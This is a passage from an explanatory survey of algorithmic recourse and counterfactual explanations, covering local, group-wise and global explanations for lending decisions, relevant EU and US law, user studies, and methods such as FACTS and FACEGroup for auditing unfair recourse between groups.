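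Jabbari's method can also advise some people not to try. In one test on artificial data, telling everyone with a reachable target to pursue it raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%, but raised the average cost of unsuccessful attempts from 0.050 to 0.121.

Ceccon and colleagues likewise choose one target score for everyone refused in a round and let the feature changes differ. They use reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward, to set targets that should remain valid for a chosen period. The reward also depends on how many people reach the target, because an extremely high target would be reliable but almost nobody could meet it. In both methods people share only a target score, so the results don't favour a single action for everyone. But they show that a lender who can accept only a limited number of people can't give reliable advice if it considers each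 person separately.

Applicants may also compete for places at several lenders. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) treats this as a problem of matching people to places. Suppose two people could each get a loan from lender A with 1 unit of effort, but A has only one place. Lender B has room for both, but would require 2 units from the first person and 5 from the second. Separate local explanations would direct both people to A. The best joint solution sends the first to B and the second to A, for a total of 3 units, whereas the reverse would take 6. However, this approach relies on a central planner, which an ordinary credit market doesn't have.

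Widespread recourse can cause harm even when places are unlimited. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 10 of whom would have repaid a loan, so it makes 10 mistakes. All 100 then improve their records just enough to reach the decision boundary, where applicants have a 50% chance of repaying. Even if their chances of repaying really have risen to 50%, approving them all leads to 50 mistakes, each of which leaves a borrower with a loan they can't repay. If only their records have improved, still only 10 will repay, and the lender makes 90 such mistakes.

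Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that recourse increases the error rate in both situations if the classifier was originally as accurate as possible and people move only to its boundary. In their tests on census income data, using the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% with logistic regression and from 16% to between 27% and 38% with five neural networks, but fell from 15% to 5% with boosted trees. Fokkema and colleagues estimated the outcomes after recourse with a separate model because the true outcomes are unknown.

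A safety margin could reduce these errors by moving people to a point where more than half of them would repay. A plausibility requirement doesn't guarantee this, because a record can resemble those of approved applicants without indicating a high chance of repayment.

The lender can also respond by making its requirements stricter. Fokkema and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it can adjust the decision boundary so that the same people get loans as before, but some of them have to change their records first. If those changes don't improve anyone's chances of repaying, the only effect is extra work. Similarly, *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) concludes from an economic model that a decision-maker able to offer recourse may impose a burdensome requirement on people it would otherwise have accepted outright.

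### What the law requires for an individual

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, in the case of the Austrian phone customer (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that under this right the person must be able to learn how the company actually used their data to reach the result.

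Recommending a single action to all refused applicants would probably not meet this standard. Telling Carol to earn £15,000 more wouldn't explain how the lender used her data, and it would overstate the increase she needed by £9,000. A group-wise explanation could do better if it gave each person their own amount. If the lender told Carol that her group needed higher incomes and that £6,000 more would have been enough for her, she would have the same information as a local explanation provides.

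Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects a person. That person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system's role may be the same for everyone, so a general description could cover it, but the main elements of the decision concern the individual. A local, group-wise or global counterfactual would not explain the system's role, so the lender would have to add that separately.

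The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on this right should check the current text.

Barocas and colleagues explain that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. A lender can't omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to say how that factor counted against the applicant. It can just list "length of residence", which leaves the applicant unsure what to change.

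The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose these people have an average income of £33,000 and an average debt of £2,000. Ruth's income lowers her score by £3,000 compared with theirs, and her debt lowers it by £12,000, so debt is her principal reason. A notice based on the global explanation would mention only income. The group-wise explanation identifies her debt, but only because her group was a good match for her.

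Local counterfactuals can also fail this test, because they identify the factors that would be easiest to change, which may not be the ones that counted most against the applicant. An old late payment could be the main reason for a refusal and never appear in a counterfactual. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with no recourse and notify developers or regulators instead. An American lender would still have to give those people its reasons, but it could add that nothing they could change would have altered the decision.

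## Whether auditors, developers and the public can understand the explanation

Ruth's local explanation is one sentence about her debt, and most people would understand it. The comparison table nevertheless lists local explanations as "complex for stakeholders", global ones as "abstract" and group-wise ones as "balanced". Calling local explanations complex makes more sense for an auditor, who may have to read 10,000 such sentences.

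Meng and colleagues make a similar point about explanations that score the importance of features. Local explanations are accurate for a single case but together don't give a clear picture of the model, while a global explanation is short but may be wrong about subgroups. Explanations for a few groups should avoid both problems. Meng and colleagues measure conciseness by counting the groups, and the count varies widely. Two groups are easy to understand, but about 17, as in one of the tests on HELOC, are much harder.

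### Three tasks for the reader

An applicant wants to understand one decision. A loan officer may need to predict how the classifier will treat other people, and an auditor or developer has to find faults in it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another.

Suppose a new applicant earns £40,000 and owes £5,000. Ruth's lender would refuse this person because their score of £25,000 is £2,000 too low. Ruth could not predict the refusal from the sentence about her own debt. The group-wise explanations show that income and debt both matter, but not that each pound of debt cancels out three pounds of income. The global explanation, "earn £15,000 more", doesn't mention debt. A loan officer who knew that this raise would get David approved with £33,000 might well assume that £40,000 was enough.

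*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested such tasks separately, using systems that make recommendations to groups. Participants found questions about what would have changed a recommendation harder than predicting recommendations or detecting errors, so a good score on one task is weak evidence about the others. Their understanding did not differ significantly whether they received a written explanation, one that also used other media, or none.

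Local counterfactuals have some experimental support. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports three experiments with 127, 136 and 211 participants, in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of individual decisions and worked slightly better than causal explanations, which give the reason for a decision. People also understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about quantities, so "find a guarantor" may be easier to understand than "reduce your debt to £1,000". This difference could matter for local, group-wise and global explanations.

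### Predicting decisions about new cases

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether people learn how a model behaves from local explanations. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them a model that estimates Dutch house prices. With the estimates, each person received either no explanation, importance scores for each feature, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature.

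After seeing 20 houses with the model's estimates and explanations, participants predicted the model's estimates for 20 new houses. None of the explanations improved these predictions significantly compared with no explanation. Interval counterfactuals did help participants judge a house's true price when they could see the model's estimate and the explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals had a smaller effect that could have been chance (p = 0.08). Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences between the three types, only between intervals and no explanation.

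Another way to help people predict decisions is to show them that several cases follow the same pattern. The idea came from work with dairy farmers, whose software predicted which cows would develop mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. The farmers were likely to see the same prediction for several similar animals. From local counterfactuals, they might learn that one cow would have stayed healthy with a cell count of 19 and another with a count of 74. A group counterfactual uses one figure, such as 54, for all the cows. In focus groups, farmers expected to learn more about patterns of illness in the herd from the group counterfactual.

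Warren, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*, tested group counterfactuals with users. Their 2023 preprint, *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, sets out the method and the results. The method starts with one case and its four most similar neighbours that have the same prediction, then takes four steps:

1. Find a local counterfactual for each of the five cases and note which features change most often.
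2. Take values for those features from real cases with the opposite prediction.
3. Substitute these values into all five records.
4. Keep the values that change the most predictions.

In one example, a classifier predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Tom works 43 hours a week, Mary 40 and Joe 22. In their local counterfactuals, they would have earned more than $50,000 if they had worked 50, 62 and 45 hours respectively. In the group counterfactual, the figure is 50 hours for everyone. To reach that shared target, Tom would have to work 7 more hours and Joe 28.

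The study had 207 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific. In a training phase, they guessed the income class of 40 people, and after each guess they saw the classifier's answer and an explanation. They then judged 40 new people without any feedback. One condition used local counterfactuals and another used group counterfactuals. A third added a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. These are the average results from the second phase and the ratings:

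| Measure | Local | Group | Group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction (sum of 8 ratings) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust (sum of 8 ratings) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The largest gap in accuracy between conditions was about one answer in 40. Neither overall accuracy nor the improvement between phases differed significantly (p = 0.84 and 0.20). A separate test showed a rising trend from local counterfactuals to group counterfactuals to group counterfactuals with a hint (p = 0.01), although people who got the hint scored slightly lower on average than those who got group counterfactuals without it.

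The ratings don't give much clearer support, since the preprint again reports rising trends but no significant differences between the conditions. It prints the same test result for confidence and satisfaction, which looks like a copying error. The published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.06 for satisfaction, so there may be a real effect. If so, it seems to come from the hint, because people were slightly less satisfied with group counterfactuals alone than with local ones.

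Warren and colleagues describe the improvements in understanding as "modest but definite", which is too strong for these results. The test may have been too easy to show a larger benefit. Participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly even in the training phase, and the study used only cases that the classifier had judged correctly, so general knowledge about who earns a high salary would have helped. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.9% between the phases, but everyone had received explanations and seen the right answers, so the rise could have come from the answers alone.

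### Finding a fault

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether people could detect racial bias. They wrote a rule-based classifier for bail decisions that required non-Caucasian defendants to change twice as many features as Caucasian defendants to get a better result. Some of the 21 participants saw a summary produced by AReS, with separate rules for each racial group. The others saw local actions averaged within each group. Each participant said whether the classifier was biased and, if so, described how. Rawal and Lakkaraju dropped one response because the two people marking the descriptions disagreed about it.

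They then repeated the test with 36 more people and two trained classifiers that also had a racial bias. The percentages they report for this second study correspond to nine people per condition:

| Classifier | Explanation | Detected bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | AReS summary | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten rules | Averaged local actions | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
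| Neural network | AReS summary | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Neural network | Averaged local actions | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | AReS summary | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | Averaged local actions | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The difference in detection for the handwritten rules is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.006 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The difference for the neural network is only suggestive (p is about 0.13 on the same test).

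The first comparison also favoured AReS heavily. The classifier was a set of rules in the format AReS produces, and AReS recovered it exactly. The averaged actions were wrong, and Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge in their appendix that averaging produced misleading summaries, which affected the participants' answers.

The lender's four applicants show how averaging can go wrong. Their average local action is to repay £2,250 and earn £3,750 more, which would not get any of them approved. An auditor who read the four original explanations would see at once that two people need to repay debt and two need to earn more. No participant saw unaveraged local explanations, so the study provides little evidence of how well auditors could use them.

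Another weakness is that all three classifiers were biased, so anyone who answered "biased" every time would have had a perfect detection score. The written descriptions are therefore better evidence than the detection scores.

The user study in *GLOBE-CE* shows how much detection and description can differ. It recruited 24 people with a background in AI and gave half of them explanations from AReS and half explanations from GLOBE-CE. Seven failed a question testing whether they understood the concepts involved. After excluding them and making the groups equal in size, the study analysed eight people per method.

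The first classifier required more changes from men on average, although it appeared to treat women worse because one of its rules required three changes from women and two from men. Of the refused women, 90% already met that rule and needed only healthcare, a single change. Of the refused men, 90% had healthcare but needed the two changes. Seven of the eight people who saw the AReS rules said that recourse was biased, but none described the bias correctly. With GLOBE-CE, seven reported a bias and all described it correctly.

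GLOBE-CE's explanation showed how many people each rule applied to. Without those numbers, readers could not tell that most women needed only one change. A rule set or a group-wise explanation could include the same numbers, so this result is better evidence for giving readers fuller information than for using any particular method.

The second classifier made recourse harder for foreign workers. Only one of the eight AReS readers noticed a bias, and none described it correctly, while five GLOBE-CE readers noticed a bias and four described it correctly. The study attributes this to the AReS rules, which were simple but asked for larger changes than people needed, and so gave readers a false picture of how difficult recourse was.

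Both studies support using summaries to find faults, but neither compares group-wise explanations with global ones. The AReS summaries were in effect group-wise, and a single action for everyone could not have shown that one group had to make more changes than another.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people from six countries, mostly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, to rank three kinds of global explanation. GLANCE produced one, a set of three actions. GLOBE-CE produced the other two, one limited to three actions and one at its default setting, with 58 to 526 actions. The default version worked for more people at a lower average cost, but participants preferred GLANCE, which scored 473 points based on their rankings, compared with 277 for the default GLOBE-CE and 241 for the three-action version.

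The last score shows that people don't always prefer the shortest explanation. Participants ranked GLOBE-CE's list of three actions below its much longer list, presumably because the three actions helped fewer people and required larger changes. The long list may also have put GLOBE-CE at a disadvantage, because the method is meant to be presented as one direction with a chart of how far people need to move along it.

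In a second part, participants chose between pairs of methods. They unanimously preferred GLANCE to methods that worked for less than 80% of people. When a competitor was better on both effectiveness and average cost, 74.5% still chose GLANCE, saying its results varied less.

Kavouras and colleagues conclude that GLANCE's explanations are more interpretable. Their study shows that readers with technical training find hundreds of actions unappealing, which matters because people may ignore an explanation they don't want to read. But they report only what people preferred. To measure comprehension, they could have described a refused applicant and asked participants which actions would work for that person, or asked them to predict the classifier's decisions. A short list of actions can be appealing and still mislead, as it would if Ruth chose to earn £9,000 more.

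Preferences can also reflect how hard people think the changes would be. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that 20 crowd-workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only about 64% of cases. In a further study, 41 people considered credit applications over two days, and a model of how people evaluate and select counterfactuals predicted their choices 84% of the time. Someone who rejects the closest counterfactual may understand it but find another change easier to make.

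Ratings have a similar limitation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) asked people on Prolific to rate 12 explanations each on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying, but a person can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. The seven AReS readers who reported a bias but described it wrongly might never have revealed their mistake in a survey of their opinions.

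### Who the participants represent

The participants in the GLANCE study represent developers reasonably well but loan applicants poorly. An applicant has little reason to care about the average cost for a population or how much it varies. If software picked the easiest action for each applicant, they would not have to read the list, and one with 500 actions could serve them better than one with three.

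Regulators may also know less about machine learning than the participants but more about lending, and some participants said that cost was hard to interpret without knowledge of the field. A regulator may have weeks to examine a classifier, and may have software for sorting a long list. None of these papers reports recruiting practising regulators or auditors. The closest evidence from domain experts is the dairy farmers' opinion that group counterfactuals would be more informative.

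Studies with the public also have limits. Nearly all of Röber and colleagues' participants had a university degree, and none was waiting for a decision about their own loan. The *GLOBE-CE* study suggests that lay readers could struggle with summaries of recourse, since seven of 24 people with AI backgrounds failed its basic check even after a short tutorial.

No user study appears to have compared all three levels. In the *CEL* benchmark, Furman and colleagues compare them only on computed measures, which don't test whether anyone understands the explanations. The "balanced" rating for group-wise explanations is therefore still a hypothesis. A direct test would give people explanations of the same classifier at each level and check their answers on all three tasks. It would also need to include some classifiers without faults, to identify readers who report bias where there is none.

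## Detecting unfair recourse between groups

Furman and colleagues rate local explanations as limited for fairness analysis, global ones as weak and group-wise ones as strong. Their experiments could not test these ratings, because none of their six datasets, in the form they used, includes sex, race or any other protected trait (a trait on which discrimination is barred). The evidence comes from other researchers who looked for discrimination directly, and most of them begin by measuring how hard it is for each group to gain approval.

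### Burden and what an average hides

The usual measure is burden, the average cost of recourse for the affected members of a group:

burden(G) = (1 / |G|) · Σ rc(x), summed over the people x in G

Here G contains the refused members of one protected group, and rc(x) is again person x's recourse cost. At Ruth's lender, the burdens are the local averages, 1.33 for the women and 1.42 for the men. An auditor can calculate burden from one local explanation per person and each person's sex.

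Burden can differ between groups even when approval rates are the same. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that uses a classifier to pick employees for promotion. The classifier picks the same share of two racial groups and rejects five people from each. The burden is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, which suggests that the classifier is harder on the second.

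However, four of the five people in the second group have a cost of at most 2, and one person with a cost of 6 raises the average. In the first group, only three people have a cost of at most 2. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2 before the next round of promotions, the first group is worse off.

Two groups can have the same burden but very different chances of approval. Suppose the costs are 1, 1, 1 and 9 in group A, and 3, 3, 3 and 3 in group B. Both groups have a burden of 3. With a budget of 2, 75% of group A can gain approval, but nobody in group B can.

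Leaving out people who have no recourse can lower a group's burden, just as it can lower the average cost of a set of actions. If the person in group A with a cost of 9 lost their recourse, the group's burden would fall from 3 to 1. An auditor could assign such people a very high cost instead, but the burden would then depend on an arbitrary number.

Burden also doesn't reflect how many people the classifier refuses. Suppose a lender refuses ten men, who each have a recourse cost of 3. It sets a stricter standard for women, so ten similar women each have a cost of 4. The lender also refuses 40 women it would have approved as men, and their average cost is 0.5. The women's burden is then (40 + 20) / 50, or 1.2, which is less than half the men's. An auditor also needs to check approval rates.

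### Two viewpoints and six definitions

Kavouras and colleagues replace the single average with several definitions of fair recourse, built into an auditing method called FACTS. They measure effectiveness from two viewpoints. Under the micro viewpoint, each person chooses whichever action suits them, so micro-effectiveness is ordinary effectiveness calculated for one group. Under the macro viewpoint, everyone in the group takes the same action, so macro-effectiveness is the largest share of the group for whom any single action works.

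If Ruth's lender offers "repay £5,000" and "earn £9,000 more", micro-effectiveness is 100% for both women and men, and macro-effectiveness is 50% for both. The macro viewpoint suits cases in which someone else pays for the change, such as when a company plans one training programme for all its rejected employees and wants to know whom it would help.

The table applies the definitions to groups A and B, with each person taking their own easiest action:

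| Definition | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | Share with recourse at any cost | 100% | 100% |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | Share with recourse at a cost of at most 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | Cost at which at least 70% have recourse | 1 | 3 |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | Share with recourse at every possible budget | Up to 75 points higher | Up to 25 points higher |
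| Equal mean recourse | Average cost | 3 | 3 |

The sixth definition, equal choice for recourse, requires each group to have the same number of sufficiently effective actions. It has only a macro version, and costs alone don't determine whether it is met.

Which group looks worse off depends on the settings as much as on the definition used. Group B looks worse off when the target is recourse for 70% of each group, but group A does when the target is everyone, because the cost is then 9 for group A and 3 for group B. Changing the budget has a similar effect at Ruth's lender. A budget of 1.2 is enough for one of the two women and neither man, so the men look worse off, but a budget of 1.6 is enough for one woman and both men, so the women do.

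The trade-off definition avoids choosing a budget by comparing the groups at all of them. Its measure is the largest gap between the two groups' shares, which is 75 percentage points for A and B. Kavouras and colleagues accept the classifier as fair if the gap is smaller than

√( −ln(α/2) · (n₀ + n₁) / (2 n₀ n₁) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and α is the chosen significance level. With α = 0.05 and four people in each group, the limit is 96 points, so even a gap of 75 points would pass. With 40 people in each group, the limit is 30 points and the same gap would fail. Passing the test can therefore mean only that the groups were too small to show a difference.

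### One action for everyone, reported by group

The macro viewpoint reports a global explanation's effectiveness separately for each protected group. This is enough to challenge the "weak" rating. If three-quarters of refused applicants are men, an action that works for 80% of all refused applicants may work for 95% of the men and only 35% of the women. The overall figure hides this gap unless the results are also counted by group.

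These are the results for single actions at Ruth's lender:

| Action | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay £5,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Earn £6,000 more | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Earn £9,000 more | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Earn £12,000 more | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Earn £15,000 more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only two people in each group, the gaps are weak evidence about the lender. They do show that one action is a poor basis for an audit, because £6,000 favours the women, £12,000 favours the men and £15,000 favours neither. Counting the actions that work for each group is also unreliable, because the result depends on how much of the group an action must work for. Five of these actions work for at least half the women and four for at least half the men, but only one works for all the women and two for all the men. A global method that gives everyone the same direction but their own magnitude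 is more informative, because the auditor can compare the whole range of magnitudes in each group.

A gap in the effectiveness of one action can also mean that the groups need different changes. In the promotion example, some employees from each racial group have identical recourse costs, but one group needs to win more valuable projects and the other needs to work faster. An action that improves one of these skills would help two-thirds of the first group and nobody in the second. The classifier requires the same effort from both groups, so the unfairness would come from a company programme that taught only that skill.

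### How FACTS searches for unfair subgroups

A classifier can treat women and men equally on average and still treat some women badly, such as those in a particular occupation. FACTS looks for such cases in five steps:

1. Find every combination of feature values that describes at least 1% of the refused women and at least 1% of the refused men. Each combination defines a subgroup.
2. Collect candidate actions from combinations of values that are common among approved people.
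3. Match each subgroup with the actions that change only features in its description.
4. Calculate the share of women and the share of men in the subgroup for whom each action works.
5. Score the difference under each definition of fairness and rank the subgroups.

Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features that an action changes, so the action has the same cost for all of them. Kavouras and colleagues see this as an advantage, because any error in the cost is the same for the women and the men.

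A test of FACTS used the Adult dataset and a logistic regression classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier gave 10,205 people in the test data the unfavourable prediction, and FACTS compared women and men in 12,880 overlapping subgroups. In the subgroup of people aged 42 to 50 who work in sales, moving to an executive or managerial job would change the prediction for about 40% of the men, but no action would change it for even 30% of the women. The overall gap in effectiveness was 32 percentage points.

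This subgroup ranks first under equal cost of effectiveness with a 30% target. Its score is infinite because no cost is high enough to reach the target for women. More than 1,500 subgroups share first place for the same reason, so the rank does not set this one apart.

An infinite score can also come from a modest difference. Another subgroup contains white people aged 42 to 50 who have never married and don't live with family. Getting married would change the prediction for 70.5% of the women, just over a 70% target, but no action reaches the target for the men. The subgroup therefore ranks first for bias against men, although the gap in effectiveness is only 11 points. It ranks 2,950th under equal effectiveness and counts as fair under equal mean recourse.

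The choice of definition also affects how much bias against women an audit finds. Among the most unfair tenth of subgroups under equal effectiveness, 1,040 show bias against women and 39 against men. Under equal mean recourse, the numbers are 565 and 540. This is probably because the mean leaves out people who have no recourse, so a subgroup in which few women have any can still have a low average cost for women. An auditor who relied on burden alone would have missed most of the disparity.

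### Auditing with a network of feasible changes

FACTS rules out a few impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but allows others that a person could hardly make. FACEGroup, a method by Fragkathoulas and colleagues, builds feasibility into the audit itself. It uses the network of real records described earlier, which they call a feasibility graph. The auditor sets the largest change that a link may represent. A low limit keeps each step small and realistic, but leaves more people with no links.

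The audit then treats approved records as destinations and tests how well a small number of them can serve each protected group. It searches for the fewest destinations that give everyone in the group a feasible option, and for the lowest cost limit at which everyone can reach a destination. Because a result may depend on one arbitrary setting, the audit also varies the number of destinations, the cost limit and the required coverage, and measures the area under each resulting curve.

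Fragkathoulas and colleagues applied this to the Adult data with a boosted-trees classifier. These are some of their results:

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest destinations that cover everyone | 9 | 12 |
| Lowest cost limit that covers everyone | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Share covered by one destination | 63% | 66% |
| Share covered by five destinations | 94% | 97% |
| Lowest cost limit that covers half the group | 0.22 | 0.20 |
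| Lowest cost limit that covers three-quarters | 0.28 | 0.30 |

They conclude that men are at a systemic disadvantage when everyone has to be covered. The rest of the table shows hardly any difference between the sexes, and the difference in group size could explain the first two rows. The published percentages match groups of 65 women and 438 men. A group nearly seven times as large is more likely to contain someone unusual, who may need a separate destination or a very large change. Comparing the women with random samples of 65 men would show how much of the difference remains at equal group sizes.

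The same problem affects the results for subgroups. Nobody can change race, so the network splits partly along racial lines, with no chain of links between people of different races. Black women need seven of the nine destinations for women, and Black people face the highest cost limit within each sex. But Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that the largest subgroups have the highest burdens, as one would expect from measures that grow with the number of people.

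The audit also leaves out anyone who has no feasible destination. These people have the worst prospects, so a complete audit would count them separately for each group.

It is more informative to compare which features have to change. The women's counterfactuals often change relationship status, while the men's rarely do and rely more on education and occupation. Two groups could have the same burden under some cost function and still differ in this way. An auditor might object to a classifier whose counterfactuals often involve marriage for women and education for men, regardless of the costs assigned to those changes.

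Many of the counterfactuals that other global methods produce are infeasible. Fragkathoulas and colleagues placed the counterfactuals from AReS and GLOBE-CE in their network and checked how many had at least one feasible link. With all the limits on change applied, the share was at most 50% on each of seven datasets, and only 1% to 2% on HELOC. FACEGroup scores 100% because it uses only feasible links, so this is not an independent test of its quality. The result does suggest that audits based on AReS or GLOBE-CE could compare groups using changes that nobody can make.

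### Group audits built from local explanations

Many audits of groups use local counterfactuals instead of group-wise explanations. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe several that generate a counterfactual for each person and then average the costs by group. They also describe PreCoF, which counts the features that local counterfactuals change. The bias is explicit if changing only a person's sex would reverse the decision. If the classifier doesn't use sex, but women's counterfactuals change different features from men's, the bias may be implicit.

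The "limited" rating is therefore accurate for a single local explanation but misleading for a collection of them. An auditor with everyone's explanations can divide them by protected group and calculate each group's burden, the share of its members whose recourse falls within any given budget, and the features that change most often.

This dependence has a drawback, because errors in the local explanations carry over into the audit. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, measured how much the method of generating counterfactuals matters. They used five datasets, three types of classifier and three generators, and sampled up to 50 refused people from each group, which gave 3,357 local counterfactuals. The generators work as follows:

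- What-If copies the nearest approved record.
- NICE also starts from real records, but substitutes one feature at a time to keep the number of changes small.
- MOC creates many altered records and improves them by an evolutionary search. Cavus and Yardimci used the one closest to the original.

The choice of generator made a significant difference to the gap in distance between groups (p = 0.014), while the type of classifier fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). What-If placed larger burdens on the disadvantaged groups, while MOC brought the gap close to zero. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that copying records, as What-If does, penalises groups with few similar records in the data. A woman may be close to the decision boundary, but if no approved applicant resembles her, the nearest record to copy will be far away.

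Their measure sets any gap against the advantaged group to zero, which exaggerates the effect of noise. If one dataset has a gap of 0.02 against women and another has a gap of 0.02 against men, the real average is zero, but their measure gives 0.01. A generator with erratic distances could therefore look unfair without favouring either group. Some samples were also very small, such as the 14 disadvantaged and 22 advantaged people from the German credit data.

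Still, an auditor has to decide whether to examine the classifier or the advice that applicants receive, because a lender with a fair classifier could be giving women worse advice. Examining the classifier requires finding the recourse that takes each person the least effort, so the auditor should use the generator that comes closest to finding it. If the audit is about the advice, the auditor should use the lender's own generator, including its faults.

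### Discovered groups and protected groups

The "strong" rating for group-wise explanations applies only if the groups are the ones an auditor wants to compare. If people are grouped by the changes they need, as Ruth and Peter are, each group may contain one woman and one man. The auditor then can't learn from the groups' recommendations how the lender treats either sex.

An auditor can use the groups a method discovers to detect unfair recourse by counting who is in each one. Suppose a method finds that some refused applicants need to repay £2,000 and others need to repay £8,000. If 70% of the women and 30% of the men are in the second group, the auditor has found a disparity and can describe it in a sentence. The auditor needs to know each applicant's sex to do this, although the grouping method does not. With the same information, the auditor could have compared local explanations, or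 the effectiveness of a global action, between women and men.

The main advantage of group-wise explanations is that they can show where a disparity lies. FACTS compares women and men within each subgroup, such as sales workers in the same age range. A difference between all women and all men might reflect the different jobs they hold. But if women have trouble getting into well-paid occupations, comparing them only with men in the same occupation would hide part of the problem.

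### Costs that the auditor has to assume

Every measure with a budget or an average depends on a cost function, and the choice of function can determine whether a classifier looks fair. Kavouras and colleagues illustrate this with two people and two actions. The first action works for both people, and the second works for only one. If the first action costs less, both people have the same recourse cost and the classifier looks fair. If the second costs less, the person it works for has an advantage.

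In their tests on Adult, they weighted a change in age at 10, marital status at 5, occupation at 4 and years of education at 3. They describe these weights as only indicative.

They respond by using two definitions that need no costs, equal effectiveness and equal choice. These still depend on which actions the auditor considers and where the threshold lies. In one subgroup of married office workers, the number of actions that worked for at least 70% of the group was six higher for men than for women, the largest such difference in the data. Most of the men's actions were variations on becoming a manager, with different hours or a different type of employer. Nearly all of them worked for exactly 70% of the men, so a threshold of 71% would have excluded them. The overall gap in effectiveness was 0.04 percentage points.

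Repeating the audit with several cost functions and thresholds is a reasonable precaution. A disparity that appears under nearly all of them deserves more attention than one that depends on a single setting.

### Small subgroups and thousands of comparisons

An audit that searches thousands of subgroups will find some large gaps by chance. If a perfectly fair classifier were tested separately at the 5% level on each of the 12,880 subgroups in the Adult data, it would fail about 640 of the tests on average. The FACTS rankings use the size of each gap but not the number of people it was calculated from.

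The COMPAS results show that a top-ranked finding can depend on a single person. FACTS found 995 subgroups among only 745 people with an unfavourable prediction. One that ranks first under equal mean recourse consists of men over 45 who face a felony charge and have no juvenile record. Reducing the charge to a misdemeanour would change the prediction for 7.14% of the Caucasian men and none of the African-American men, which again gives an infinite score. These percentages correspond to one of 14 Caucasian men and none of 33 African-American men. If one success were assigned at random among these 47 men, it would go to a Caucasian man about 30% of the time.

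Raising the minimum subgroup size would remove many such findings, but could also hide discrimination against a small group. Kavouras and colleagues consider the ability to examine small subgroups a strength, because someone could otherwise define larger groups so that biases cancel out. An auditor can keep the small subgroups and guard against chance findings by searching half of the data and testing the results on the other half. A subgroup with 14 people on one side would rarely pass this test, and the auditor could then collect more records before accusing anyone of discrimination.

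### The same person with a different protected trait

Comparing groups can also miss unfairness that begins before the lender sees an application. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues propose a different test in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2022). As Kavouras and colleagues describe it, recourse is fair to an individual if it would have taken the same effort had that person's protected trait been different.

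Suppose employers in Ruth's city pay women £3,000 a year less than men for the same work. Her lender doesn't use sex as a feature, so changing "female" to "male" on her form would have no effect. But if Ruth had been a man, her income would have been £33,000. She would have needed to repay £4,000 instead of £5,000, and her recourse cost would have been 1.33 instead of 1.67. Under the causal test, this difference is unfair, even though the lender would treat a man with Ruth's actual record the same way.

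The test requires a causal model of how sex affects income, debt and every other relevant feature. Kavouras and colleagues reject it as impractical for this reason and prefer to compare subpopulations. Their objection is reasonable, because two plausible models of the labour market could lead to opposite conclusions about Ruth's case. But comparing subpopulations doesn't avoid the causal question, since comparing women and men with the same income already assumes that the lender need not account for the difference in pay.

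### Explanations that only look fair

An auditor who relies on explanations can also be deceived. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that someone can train a classifier so that a standard search finds equally difficult recourse for two groups. After a slight change to the favoured group's records, the same search finds much easier recourse for that group. The classifier therefore looks fair on the records the auditor tests, but people who know about the change have an advantage.

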